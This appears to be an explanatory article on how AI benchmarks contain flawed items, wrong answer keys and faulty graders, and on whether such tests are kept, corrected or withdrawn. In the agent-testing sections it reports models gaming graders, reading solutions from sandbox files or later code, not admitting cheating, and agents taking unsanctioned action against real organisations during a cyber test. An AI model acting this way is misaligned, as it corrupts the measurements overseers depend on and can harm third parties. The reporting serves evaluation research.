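# How AI safety evaluations should report flawed tests, known hazards and gaps in coverage

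## What is an AI evaluation made of, and what can go wrong with it?

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input, collects the output and applies a rule to decide whether the system succeeded. Developers run evaluations to see whether a new model improves on the last one. Governments and independent testers run them to learn what a malicious user could do with a model. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can break into a web server, and others measure behaviour, such as whether it will write hateful text on request. A *benchmark* is a published test with a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule, which people use to compare models.

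Benchmarks, like exam papers, contain mistakes. A question may have two right answers, or the marking software may reject a correct one. Often nobody notices until the results are public, and the evaluators then have to decide what to do with the test and what to tell the people who relied on it.

### From a question to a published table

A benchmark consists of *items*, each a single question or task. Every item has an *answer key*, which is the reference answer or, for a practical task, the end state that counts as success. Publications use different terms for an item. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI developer Anthropic, uses "task", while the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, uses "test item".

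*Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a benchmark in which the answer key for one question was "$5". The question could, for example, be a sum about shopping.

The *harness*, which comes first, is the software that presents items to a model, gives it any tools it needs, runs it and records the result. For the shopping sum, it adds a standard instruction to the question. Evaluators make many choices at this stage. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compared four widely used code libraries for GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The libraries gave different instructions and had default "temperatures" ranging from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. When Epoch varied these settings on one open model, the average score moved between 74% and 80%, a spread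 it could not distinguish from chance on 198 questions. The wording could matter more for the shopping sum, where an instruction to answer with a dollar sign and a numeral might have prevented all the problems described below.

The model then attempts the item. One attempt by one model at one item is a *run*, and in this run the model replies "5 dollars". The harness usually reaches the model through a hosting company, and Epoch AI found that some hosts sent back empty or cut-off replies, or turned requests away because too many had arrived. An evaluator who counts such a failure as a wrong answer lowers the model's score for a fault that isn't the model's.

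An AI agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, for instance to edit files or run programs. Testing an agent requires a *sandbox*, the closed computing environment in which it works during the test. A test that only asks a model to do a sum doesn't need one. A run's *isolation conditions* are whatever it can reach from the sandbox (the network, files, the history of the code, other runs, memory, computing power).

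Next, the *grader* decides whether the reply passes. A grader may be a person, another model or code. Here it is code that compares the reply with the key character by character, so "5 dollars" and "$5.00" both fail. The harness then calculates the percentage of replies that passed, so a correct answer in the wrong format lowers the score as much as a wrong answer. Finally, the maintainers of a leaderboard publish the percentage in a table beside other models' scores.

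One model in that table scores slightly lower on arithmetic than its neighbour, perhaps only because it tends to write out the word "dollars". Both models took the same test, so their scores have what evaluators call *comparability*, meaning that no difference in the test itself accounts for the gap. But the test's marking method, which was the same for both models, was wrong.

### Three kinds of flawed question

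The Stanford article describes *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 study in which Truong, Tu and colleagues looked for bad items in nine benchmarks. Using the records of 40 to 91 models per benchmark, they calculated whether the models that passed each item also tended to pass the others, as they should in a sound test of a single ability. Where the correlation was weak or negative, a human expert read the item. The method can only flag items that may be bad, because it assumes that one average score sums up a model fairly well, which is not true of every benchmark. The experts' reviews produced three categories.

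Some items are worded ambiguously, so the question has several reasonable readings but the answer key accepts only one. An example comes from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark built around harmful requests. One item, written in thick mock-Australian slang, is a request for a graphic-novel character, a scheming South Asian "bird" (slang for a woman) who runs a technology company. It tests whether the model will produce a negative stereotype of her. Models that miss the slang write about actual birds and score better, so the item credits them with safety for misunderstanding the request.

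Other items have a wrong answer key. In ThaiExam, a Thai-language benchmark, one item requires the model to count the nouns in a short passage, which has seven. The software that scanned the printed exam misread the Thai numeral seven as the similar-looking three, so the correct answer is missing from the options. Truong and colleagues also found a medical item whose keyed answer is that blood lactate falls during hard exercise, when in fact it rises.

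The "$5" case belongs to the remaining category, faulty grading, in which the marking is wrong even though the question and answer key are sound. Truong and colleagues found a similar case in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. The answer to one question is seven dollars, and the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gives prices to two decimal places. Agent tests have the same problem. CORE-Bench tasks involve reproducing published results, and Anthropic describes a grader there that expected "96.124991…" and penalised "96.12".

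A specialist can spot ambiguous wording or a wrong key by reading the item, but finding faulty grading also requires reading the models' replies, which takes far longer. After correcting the key or improving the grading code, an evaluator can *re-grade*, meaning score the saved replies again, without running any model. Rewording a question requires fresh runs, because no model has yet seen the new wording.

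### What agents add

When an agent is tested, the grader usually checks what the agent did to its environment. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to complete the task only if it has the ability under test (task validity), and a passing grade should mean that the agent completed the task (outcome validity). Agent tests can fail both conditions in ways that are rarely possible in a written exam.

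The task may contain a loophole. In the airline section of τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Some are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and for these the correct outcome is an unchanged booking database. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that only returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

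CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a more safety-relevant loophole in its private version of CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill. GPT-4o was supposed to freeze a server by exploiting a particular known weakness. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped, so the run passed.

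An agent may also be able to find the answer instead of solving the task. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file inside the sandbox. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix old bugs in real software, OpenAI's o3 downloaded a later version of the program and read how its programmers had fixed the bug. Anthropic found that its own model had gained an advantage in some internal tests from code history left by earlier runs.

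Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, call this "solution contamination", and they call exploiting a gap in the scoring "grader gaming". They treat both as cheating because both undermine the measurement. CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has since reported that every model it tested for such behaviour attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

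One of these faults is a grader that never runs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a case on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public table that includes τ-bench. The τ-bench grader starts when a conversation formally ends, either because the agent hands the customer over to a human colleague or because the simulated customer answers a message with a stop signal. HAL's general-purpose agent finished its job, sent one closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually did not reply with the stop signal, so the grader did not run and the harness stored a zero. The *graded fraction*, the share of runs that reached the grader, was 51% for this agent and 98% for another agent written specifically for the benchmark.

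Liu then graded the missing runs from the saved records. On tasks that required a change to the database, 23 of these runs had made the change correctly but had been counted as failures. Most of the agent's overall gain, though, came from tasks that any run passes if it leaves the database untouched. The same weakness let Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent pass, so even the corrected score should be interpreted with some care.

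### Flaws, silent errors, silent changes and known hazards

A *flaw* is any defect in the items, keys, grader, harness or sandbox, whether or not anyone has noticed it. For example, the grader that rejects "5 dollars" has a flaw.

A *silent error* is a fault that yields a plausible score and no warning. If a harness crashes halfway through a test, someone soon repairs it. But HAL's ungraded runs produced zeros, which look like the scores of an agent that failed. Liu found another silent error in the leaderboard's cost column, which lists a believable $149.98 for a set of runs that cost $74.99.

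A *silent change* is an alteration to a test, score or report that readers do not hear about. The maintainers of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, came close to making one when they changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. They listed the fixes in their release notes but did not warn readers that older and newer scores were no longer comparable.

A *known hazard* is a defect or danger in the test materials that the evaluator knows of and that could mislead readers or cause harm. The harm can extend beyond readers, as in AISI's *Incident Report*, which concerns a test of hacking ability that gave agents open internet access with some safety filters off. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers, and it emerged that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security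 Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI said that faulty set-up had led some agents to conclude, wrongly, that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty set-up cannot be the full explanation, because other agents had all the instructions they needed and behaved the same way.

Other known hazards affect only how readers understand an evaluation. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons for AI agents, documents one such hazard in its sources. One source, a public collection, has 98,380 entries, 157 of them confirmed as malicious, but does not include the malicious packages themselves. A reader who took the size of the collection as the amount of testable material would greatly overestimate it.

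A fault can move between these categories. The ungraded runs on HAL were a silent error until Liu reported them on 3 September 2026. The maintainers confirmed the problem and put a dated notice on the leaderboard in early October, which made it a known and disclosed hazard. If they had replaced the old numbers without saying so, that would have been a silent change.

### The dilemma

If the maintainers of the shopping benchmark learn about the "5 dollars" error and leave the test alone, it will keep failing correct answers, and every new table will repeat the mistake. If they repair the grader, later models will take an easier test than earlier ones did, and nobody will be able to tell from two scores how much of a rise is due to the model. This problem remains even when the repair is careful. When the maintainers of τ²-bench corrected the grading of its banking tasks, they announced it and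 warned that scores from before and after were not comparable. Liu's check found no pass that had turned into a fail, but the correction still moved one model, gemini-3-flash, from ninth place to a tie for fifth without any change in its answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to use the same graders for every model they compare, but its version-numbering scheme shows that it also expects them to keep fixing bugs. Whether to keep, correct or withdraw a test depends largely on what people use its scores for.

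Deciding whether to release a model is the most demanding use of an evaluation. Stanford HAI warns that developers may hold a model back because of unreliable scores, and releasing an unsafe model because of such scores is at least as worrying. In a test of hacking skill, a grader that never runs makes a dangerous model look harmless. In a test of behaviour like AIR-Bench, a misread question can make a careless model look safe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' safety evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

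A fault can also affect a release decision even when it doesn't affect rankings. If it lowers every model's score by about five points, the ranking stays the same, but the error may change whether a developer concludes that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download is irreversible, whereas maintainers can correct a leaderboard a year later.

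## How much can flawed test materials distort a result?

The damage depends on how many items are flawed and on how each model happens to do on them. Let r be the share of flawed items, a a model's accuracy on the sound items, and b the rate at which its replies match the flawed keys. The model's observed score is then

(1 − r)a + rb

For a hard science exam, r = 0.18 is realistic. If two models answer 90% and 95% of the sound items correctly and neither ever matches a flawed key, b is 0 for both, and they score 73.8% and 77.9%. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 4.1, and even a perfect model could only reach 82%. If the test has leaked into the weaker model's training data and that model has memorised half of the wrong keys, its b rises to 0.5. This adds 9 points, so it scores 82.8% and overtakes the better model.

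If a fraction r of test items is flawed, the weaker model overtakes the stronger one only when its advantage on the flawed items exceeds (1 − r)/r times its deficit on the sound ones. With 18% of items flawed and a deficit of 5 points, the required advantage is about 23 points. With 5% flawed, it rises to 95 points, which is close to impossible. If the deficit is 1 point, however, an advantage of 19 points is enough at 5%. A small share of flawed items can therefore change the order of models with similar scores, but is unlikely to reverse a large difference.

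The equation assumes r is the same for every model, which isn't always true. On the HAL leaderboard, for example, the grader missed about half of one agent's runs and 2% of another's.

### GSM8K and how to find bad items

The best models answer nearly every question correctly on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, so their scores are close together. An earlier revision found that 88 of its 997 questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key. Truong and colleagues call this about 5%, but it is nearly 9%. They report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top after it. If 9% of questions are flawed, they can create a gap of at most 9 points between two equally able models, so a model can only move that far in the ranking when many models have similar scores.

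Faulty grading may do more damage than faulty questions. Truong and colleagues also examined the first 100 GSM8K questions together with the replies and grades on HELM, a public leaderboard. They judged about 30 of the 100 invalid, nearly all because of the grader. The grader took the last number in a reply as the answer, so it could pick up a number the model was only repeating from the question. This fault and the rejection of "$7.00" penalise only some ways of writing an answer, so b can differ between two models that are equally good at arithmetic. The 30% overstates r, though, because the grader still accepted correct replies in the format it expected.

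The statistical check that Truong and colleagues use to find such items starts from the common practice of summing up a model in one average score. If that score really captures everything the test reveals about a model, the chance of passing an item has to follow a simple formula, the Rasch model:

P(pass) = σ(θ − z)

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A more able model has a better chance on every item, so models that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other, and two items should correlate negatively only by chance. A wrong answer key can reverse this pattern, because able models give the true answer and fail, while weaker ones sometimes pass by giving the keyed answer.

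Truong and colleagues calculated three versions of this signal: an item's average correlation with the other items, the strength of those links relative to chance, and its correlation with the total score. Each version caught some bad items that the others missed. Experts then read the 50 items in each of nine benchmarks that looked most suspicious on the first version. In the best case, 42 of the 50 flagged items (84%) had real flaws. That figure can't be used to estimate r because the experts read only the most suspicious items. On GSM8K, the expert found 16 bad questions that the earlier revision had missed.

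The method needs many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It also can't assess an item that every model fails, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. This is a serious limitation for exams designed to be too hard for every model.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is one such exam. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI assembled its 2,500 questions, mostly written by academics, after models had come close to full marks on older tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and a question advanced only if the models failed. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human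 review.

This filter concentrates errors. If one draft in twenty has a wrong key and the models can solve four fifths of the sound drafts, the sound questions left after filtering equal 19% of the original pool. Nearly all the wrongly keyed drafts, which were 5% of the pool, also survive, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. They now make up about a fifth of the remaining questions. Human reviewers should catch them, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

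*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit, also covered by The Decoder, of 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from the exam. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the questions with its own literature-searching agent and independent specialists. It found that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

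HLE's organisers responded with their own expert review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer dissented, so the counting rule may explain much of the difference between the earlier audit's 29% and their 18%. Both audits covered only part of the exam, and the 18% measures disagreement among experts, some of whom may have been wrong.

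In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, and experts settled on final versions of 1,143. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain".

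More than 668 questions were usable before the repairs, because many repairs changed only the written explanation of the answer, which does not affect scoring. The uncertain group partly reflects the limits of the auditors' expertise, because they attempted repairs only in mathematics, the natural sciences, medicine and computing.

Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and their main results table lists seven. All seven scored higher after the repairs, by 8 to 11.5 percentage points. For example, GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4%. On the questions whose wording or answer key had changed, the gains were 30 to 40 points. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on changed questions suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a flaw that affected scoring. This rough estimate of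 r falls between the 18% and 29% from the smaller audits.

The ranking of the seven models did not change, except that one tie was broken. In the equation, b was low for all of them, between 8% and 20%, so the flaws lowered all their scores together. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first, but this shift was too small to affect the overall ranking.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these gains. The auditors consulted models' answers when deciding which keys were wrong, and changing a key to match those answers raises the models' scores whether or not the new key is correct. Also, Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Max-Thinking was one of the models tested, although its gain was among the smaller ones. All seven models did better on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole, which could mean that models' answers influenced the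 repairs. It could equally mean that some of these questions were never difficult and the models had been marked wrong only because the keys were wrong.

The flaws also distorted calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, which matters for safety. Phan and colleagues asked models how confident they were in each answer and found that they were often confidently wrong. But some of the answers marked wrong were probably right. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, where 0 is perfect.

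### Safety scores that move with the format

A test can distort a result even when every answer key is correct. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores hold when a developer puts a model inside a scaffold, software that organises its work, for instance by splitting up a task or adding a critic (also described in the LessWrong post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*). The study was inspired by a joint exercise in late 2024, in which government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran GSM8K on the same model and got different results. The institutes traced the discrepancy to differences in how they extracted answers and how long a reply they allowed.

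Gringras preregistered the main study, filing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The study compared six models with and without three scaffolds on tests of social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and produced 60,112 scored responses. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point, while the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points.

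Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has separate calls to the model answer them, and combines the results. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, but when Gringras inspected what the separate calls received, the answer options were almost always missing, so the model was answering an open question. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the apparent loss of safety for four of the five models in this check, and none of it for the fifth, Llama 4. For those four models, a good part of the apparent loss therefore came from the scaffold changing the questions.

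Gringras then gave five models 220 questions in both formats:

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On sycophancy, even the top-scoring model changed with the test format. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75% to 60% in the open-ended version.

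These differences are larger than the average effect of any scaffold except map-reduce, but they are weaker evidence than the main study. Gringras fixed the design in advance but classes the experiment as exploratory, and some samples were small (30 questions for TruthfulQA). Part of each difference may also come from the scoring, because software extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones. A judge that was lenient on every test would also have raised the two non-safety scores, which did not rise, but the judge could still have been lenient on particular tests.

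The study also had several errors. The LessWrong post reported a BBQ difference of 16.2 points, with a multiple-choice score of 83.0%. The October revision gives a score of 94.3% and a difference of 4.8 points, so the post's difference is more than three times the revised one. A bug in the software that extracted answers had created a false gap of 48 points on one test, and Gringras noticed it only by reading replies beside their scores. The first set of "sycophancy" questions turned out to contain factual questions about AI systems, which don't test sycophancy (r = 1 in the equation). Gringras found proper questions and kept the old ones as the control in the table.

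### When a label is contested

Setting r in the equation requires someone to decide which items are flawed. That is usually possible in mathematics, and it can be possible for factual questions too. For example, blood lactate rises during hard exercise, so an answer key that marks the opposite as correct is wrong. But a safety label often records a judgement about harm, and careful people can disagree about that judgement without either being mistaken.

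Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm in their field. Reaching acceptable agreement took training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Another developer considered disagreement part of the subject, because the stereotypes that matter in a Western country may not be the ones that matter elsewhere, and wanted a benchmark to cover the range of views instead of forcing a single answer. The interviews show that benchmark developers disagree about whether low agreement is a defect, but five are too few to show how common either view is.

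In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that the developers of 198 of them (94%) acknowledged some uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. Li and colleagues cite this figure as the share that disclosed uncertainty about item labels, but it also includes uncertainty about the evaluator, unstable model behaviour and data sampling. The share that disclosed uncertainty about labels may well be lower.

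Some developers drop items on which raters disagree. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the borderline requests, where a model's judgement matters most. Yu and colleagues argue that when demographic groups consistently rate the same scenario differently, the disagreement is "signal, not noise", because it reveals whose values the test reflects.

Automated graders are also less consistent on these judgements. Gringras had a second model re-score 50 responses from each safety test. On a scale where 0 is the agreement chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were above 0.9 for bias and truthfulness but only 0.49 for refusals, where the grader must judge whether a model was right to help or decline.

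An evaluator can correct a wrong answer key, but when raters disagree about a label, it is more honest to publish the score under each standard than to pick one. Suppose a test has 100 items, 15 of them contested. A model gives the accepted response on 80 of the other 85 and sides with the stricter raters on all 15 contested items. It scores 95% by the stricter standard and 80% by the more permissive one. Publishing both scores shows readers how much of the result depends on a choice of values.

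### False reassurance and false alarm

Whether an error is dangerous depends on what the test measures and which way the error moves the score. A high score is worrying on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, but reassuring on a refusal test, which measures how often a model declines harmful requests.

| | Error lowers the score | Error raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | False reassurance | False alarm |
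| Refusal test | False alarm | False reassurance |

Wrong answer keys usually lower scores, since a capable model seldom gives the same wrong answer as the key. The repairs to HLE raised every model's score for this reason. HLE excludes questions about weapons of mass destruction, so its errors did not hide a dangerous capability. But if developers built a test of weapons knowledge the same way, keeping only the questions that models fail, its errors would tend to make models look less dangerous than they are. Loopholes have the opposite effect. For instance, the run in which GPT-4o froze a server with random data could cause a false alarm.

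A common shortcut for grading refusal tests is to search responses for keywords, which tends to make models look less safe than they are. Gringras found that this method mistook long, explanatory refusals for partial compliance. The AIR-Bench item about the South Asian "bird" has the more worrying effect of making a model look safer than it is.

A false alarm can delay a release. It may also lead a developer to train the model to refuse more, until it rejects harmless requests too. False reassurance is generally worse, because it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

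An evaluator who knows r but not b can still work out how far a score might be off. If the published score is S, accuracy on the sound items must lie between (S − r)/(1 − r) and S/(1 − r), with 0% and 100% as outer limits. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that reaches 50% on a test of dangerous biology, and a new model scores 47.6%. If 18% of the items are flawed, the model's accuracy on the sound ones could be anywhere from 36% to 58%. The developer should plan for 58% until someone has checked the keys. On a refusal test, the cautious figure is the lower one. With the same share of flawed items, a score of 77.9% could mean the model refuses only 73% of the harmful requests in the sound items.

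## Should a flawed published test be kept, corrected or withdrawn?

Bounds like these help a developer cope with a flawed test for a while, but its maintainers still have to decide what to do with it. They can leave it unchanged, repair it or tell everyone to stop using it, and each option has serious defenders.

### The case for keeping

If a test never changes, anyone can reproduce its results. Someone who doubts a score from two years ago can run the same items through the same grader, and researchers can compare this year's model with earlier ones.

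Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built MaliciousSkillBench, the benchmark of malicious add-ons for AI agents, on this principle. They froze one revision of each of 13 public sources and derived a single master table of 9,740 add-ons. When 34 add-ons were labelled "malicious" in one source and "benign" in another, the researchers left them all out of the main test instead of re-judging them, and kept them for later study of the inconsistency.

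Keeping a test's labels unchanged makes its results easier to interpret. A simple word-based classifier scored 0.932 out of 1 when its training and test add-ons came from the same mix of sources, and 0.665 when the test add-ons came from sources absent from its training data. Both scores use the same table and labels, so relabelling cannot explain the drop.

Keeping a flawed test also lets readers follow a trend, as long as r and b stay constant. The flaws then shrink a rise from one year to the next in the same proportion as a gap between two models, so the chart understates the rise but still shows it.

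This defence fails once the best models answer nearly all the sound items correctly. Scores then level off just below 1 − r, and readers may mistake a limit set by the answer key for a limit of the models. The defence also fails if b rises because newer models have memorised the flawed keys.

### The case for correcting

Ryan Marten takes the opposite view in *Continuous Benchmarks*, an essay from the team behind Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Marten argues that benchmarks are software and need the same upkeep. A typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, and it runs on an operating system and other programs that are vastly larger. Nobody can tell whether such a task is correct just by reading it. New agents reveal faults when they attempt it, because they find valid solutions and loopholes that the builders hadn't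 thought of.

On this view, freezing a test means ignoring what its users learn about it. Marten says that large parts of a popular benchmark are usually broken, and that people eventually find out which parts, but the faults stay until models have mastered the sound tasks and everyone abandons the benchmark. Marten would instead release tasks early, invite bug reports, ship fixes often and redo only the results that a fix affects.

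Each change would first have to pass checks that take little effort. An agent that holds the reference solution must get full marks, an agent that does nothing must get none, and an agent told to cheat must not succeed. The do-nothing check would have exposed the weakness that Zhu and colleagues found in τ-bench.

Marten is also promoting Harbor, the software the team uses for this upkeep, and the essay contains no measurements of how well the approach works. The approach would also make it harder to compare new models with old ones. Maintainers would drop tasks that had become too easy and add harder ones, so after enough releases the test would have little in common with the original. A comparison would then require running the old model again, which may not be possible because developers do switch off old models.

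### The case for withdrawing

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that evaluators should actively retire outdated or flawed tests. They define "deprecating" a benchmark as ceasing to evaluate current and future models on it. They worry that people keep trusting a famous test out of habit. Its scores may then exaggerate what models can do, hide a dangerous ability or help a developer pass off general progress as progress in safety, which the paper calls "safety-washing".

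They give seven reasons for deprecating a test. Models may be close to full marks, or may have memorised the items. One answer may be so common that a model scores well by always giving it. The answer key may contain too many errors. The task may no longer matter, the assumptions behind it may no longer hold, or the meaning of its words may have shifted. Their example of a faulty answer key is MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where an earlier study had found errors in about 6.5% of questions overall but in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. Misjudging a model's ability matters more for safety in virology than in most school subjects.

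San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical thresholds. They compare their list to case law, in which precedents accumulate. A few wrong answer keys, leaked items or an unbalanced mix of them may only require "partial deprecation", which in practice means publishing a corrected version. They reserve full withdrawal mainly for tests that have an obsolete task, failed assumptions or a substantial portion of bad data. Even then, researchers would keep access to an archived copy.

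San Joaquin and colleagues' most contentious proposal is to let outsiders deprecate a test, because some builders have abandoned their benchmarks and others have reasons not to act. The EU's AI Office, for instance, could publish a list of deprecated benchmarks for safety-critical abilities, and the builders could appeal. The researchers also argue that a benchmark is easier to retire than training data, because evaluators can immediately run existing models on its replacement. But this only helps if the replacement is better, and the history of SWE-bench shows that it may not be.

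### FrontierMath: a correction

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a script checks the answer.

Early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were low. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. A year later, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gave an estimate of 7% for the original release. Epoch then knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

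All of these figures were far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch warned on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 came out on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350, and links to version 1. The earlier reviewers probably missed so many errors because checking such a problem properly can take as long as solving it.

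Models ranked similarly on the new version and all scored higher, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3, the main set, and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems.

The errors had probably misled Epoch itself. Its 2025 analysis pooled all its runs from many models and found that 165 of the 290 problems in the main set (57%) had been solved at least once. With further attempts, the same models solved fewer and fewer new problems, and Epoch estimated that the total would level off below 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were likely out of reach for the models of the day.

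The 2026 audit then found faults in 43% of the main set, leaving 57% sound. The models of 2025 may therefore already have solved most of the problems that had a correct answer key. Their score matches the share of sound problems exactly, which is surely partly luck, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a flawed problem, for example by guessing what its writer meant. But faults in the test caused some of the apparent limit on the models' performance.

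The correction's effect on any one model's score is harder to determine. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article based partly on a secondary leaderboard, reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% before the corrections to 72.5% after, and attributes most of the increase to them.

The corrections don't easily explain the whole rise. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the old Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so 35% means 17 solved. The new one has 41, so 72.5% means about 30. Epoch repaired only 12 problems in this tier, and GPT-5.5 would have had to solve nearly all of them to account for the difference, although it had solved little more than half of the problems that were sound from the start. The two scores come from different reports, and the second has a margin of error of 7 points, so chance or different settings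 may account for part of the rise.

FrontierMath was well suited to correction because mathematicians can usually establish the right answer and most of the problems are private. OpenAI has access to many of them, but on version 1, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the problems OpenAI could see in full and its scores on those Epoch had held back. There was therefore no clear sign of memorisation that would undermine a corrected test.

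By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the repaired Tier 4 and described the tier as saturated. On version 1, where 38% of Tier 4 was flawed, even a perfect model might have scored little more than 60%, and the test would have seemed useful for years to come. By San Joaquin and colleagues' criteria, Tier 4 is now a candidate for retirement because models have become too good at it.

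Epoch had meanwhile announced a different kind of test, FrontierMath Erdős, which appears in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. It consists of 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026, written in the formal language Lean so that a computer can check any proof. A test like this has no answer key that could contain errors, but experts can still make mistakes when translating a problem into Lean.

### SWE-bench Verified: a withdrawal

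SWE-bench Verified, the test in which models fix old bugs in real software, was itself a corrected version of the 2023 SWE-bench. Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and published the 500 that passed. Safety was one reason for the review. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

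For each task, a model receives a bug report and the code as it was before the bug was fixed. Its solution succeeds if it passes hidden tests taken from the original programmers' fix.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks reviewed.

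In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests were too narrow. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a correct solution that uses another name crashes. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, the programmers of a mathematics library fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three fixes, but the task describes only one of the bugs.

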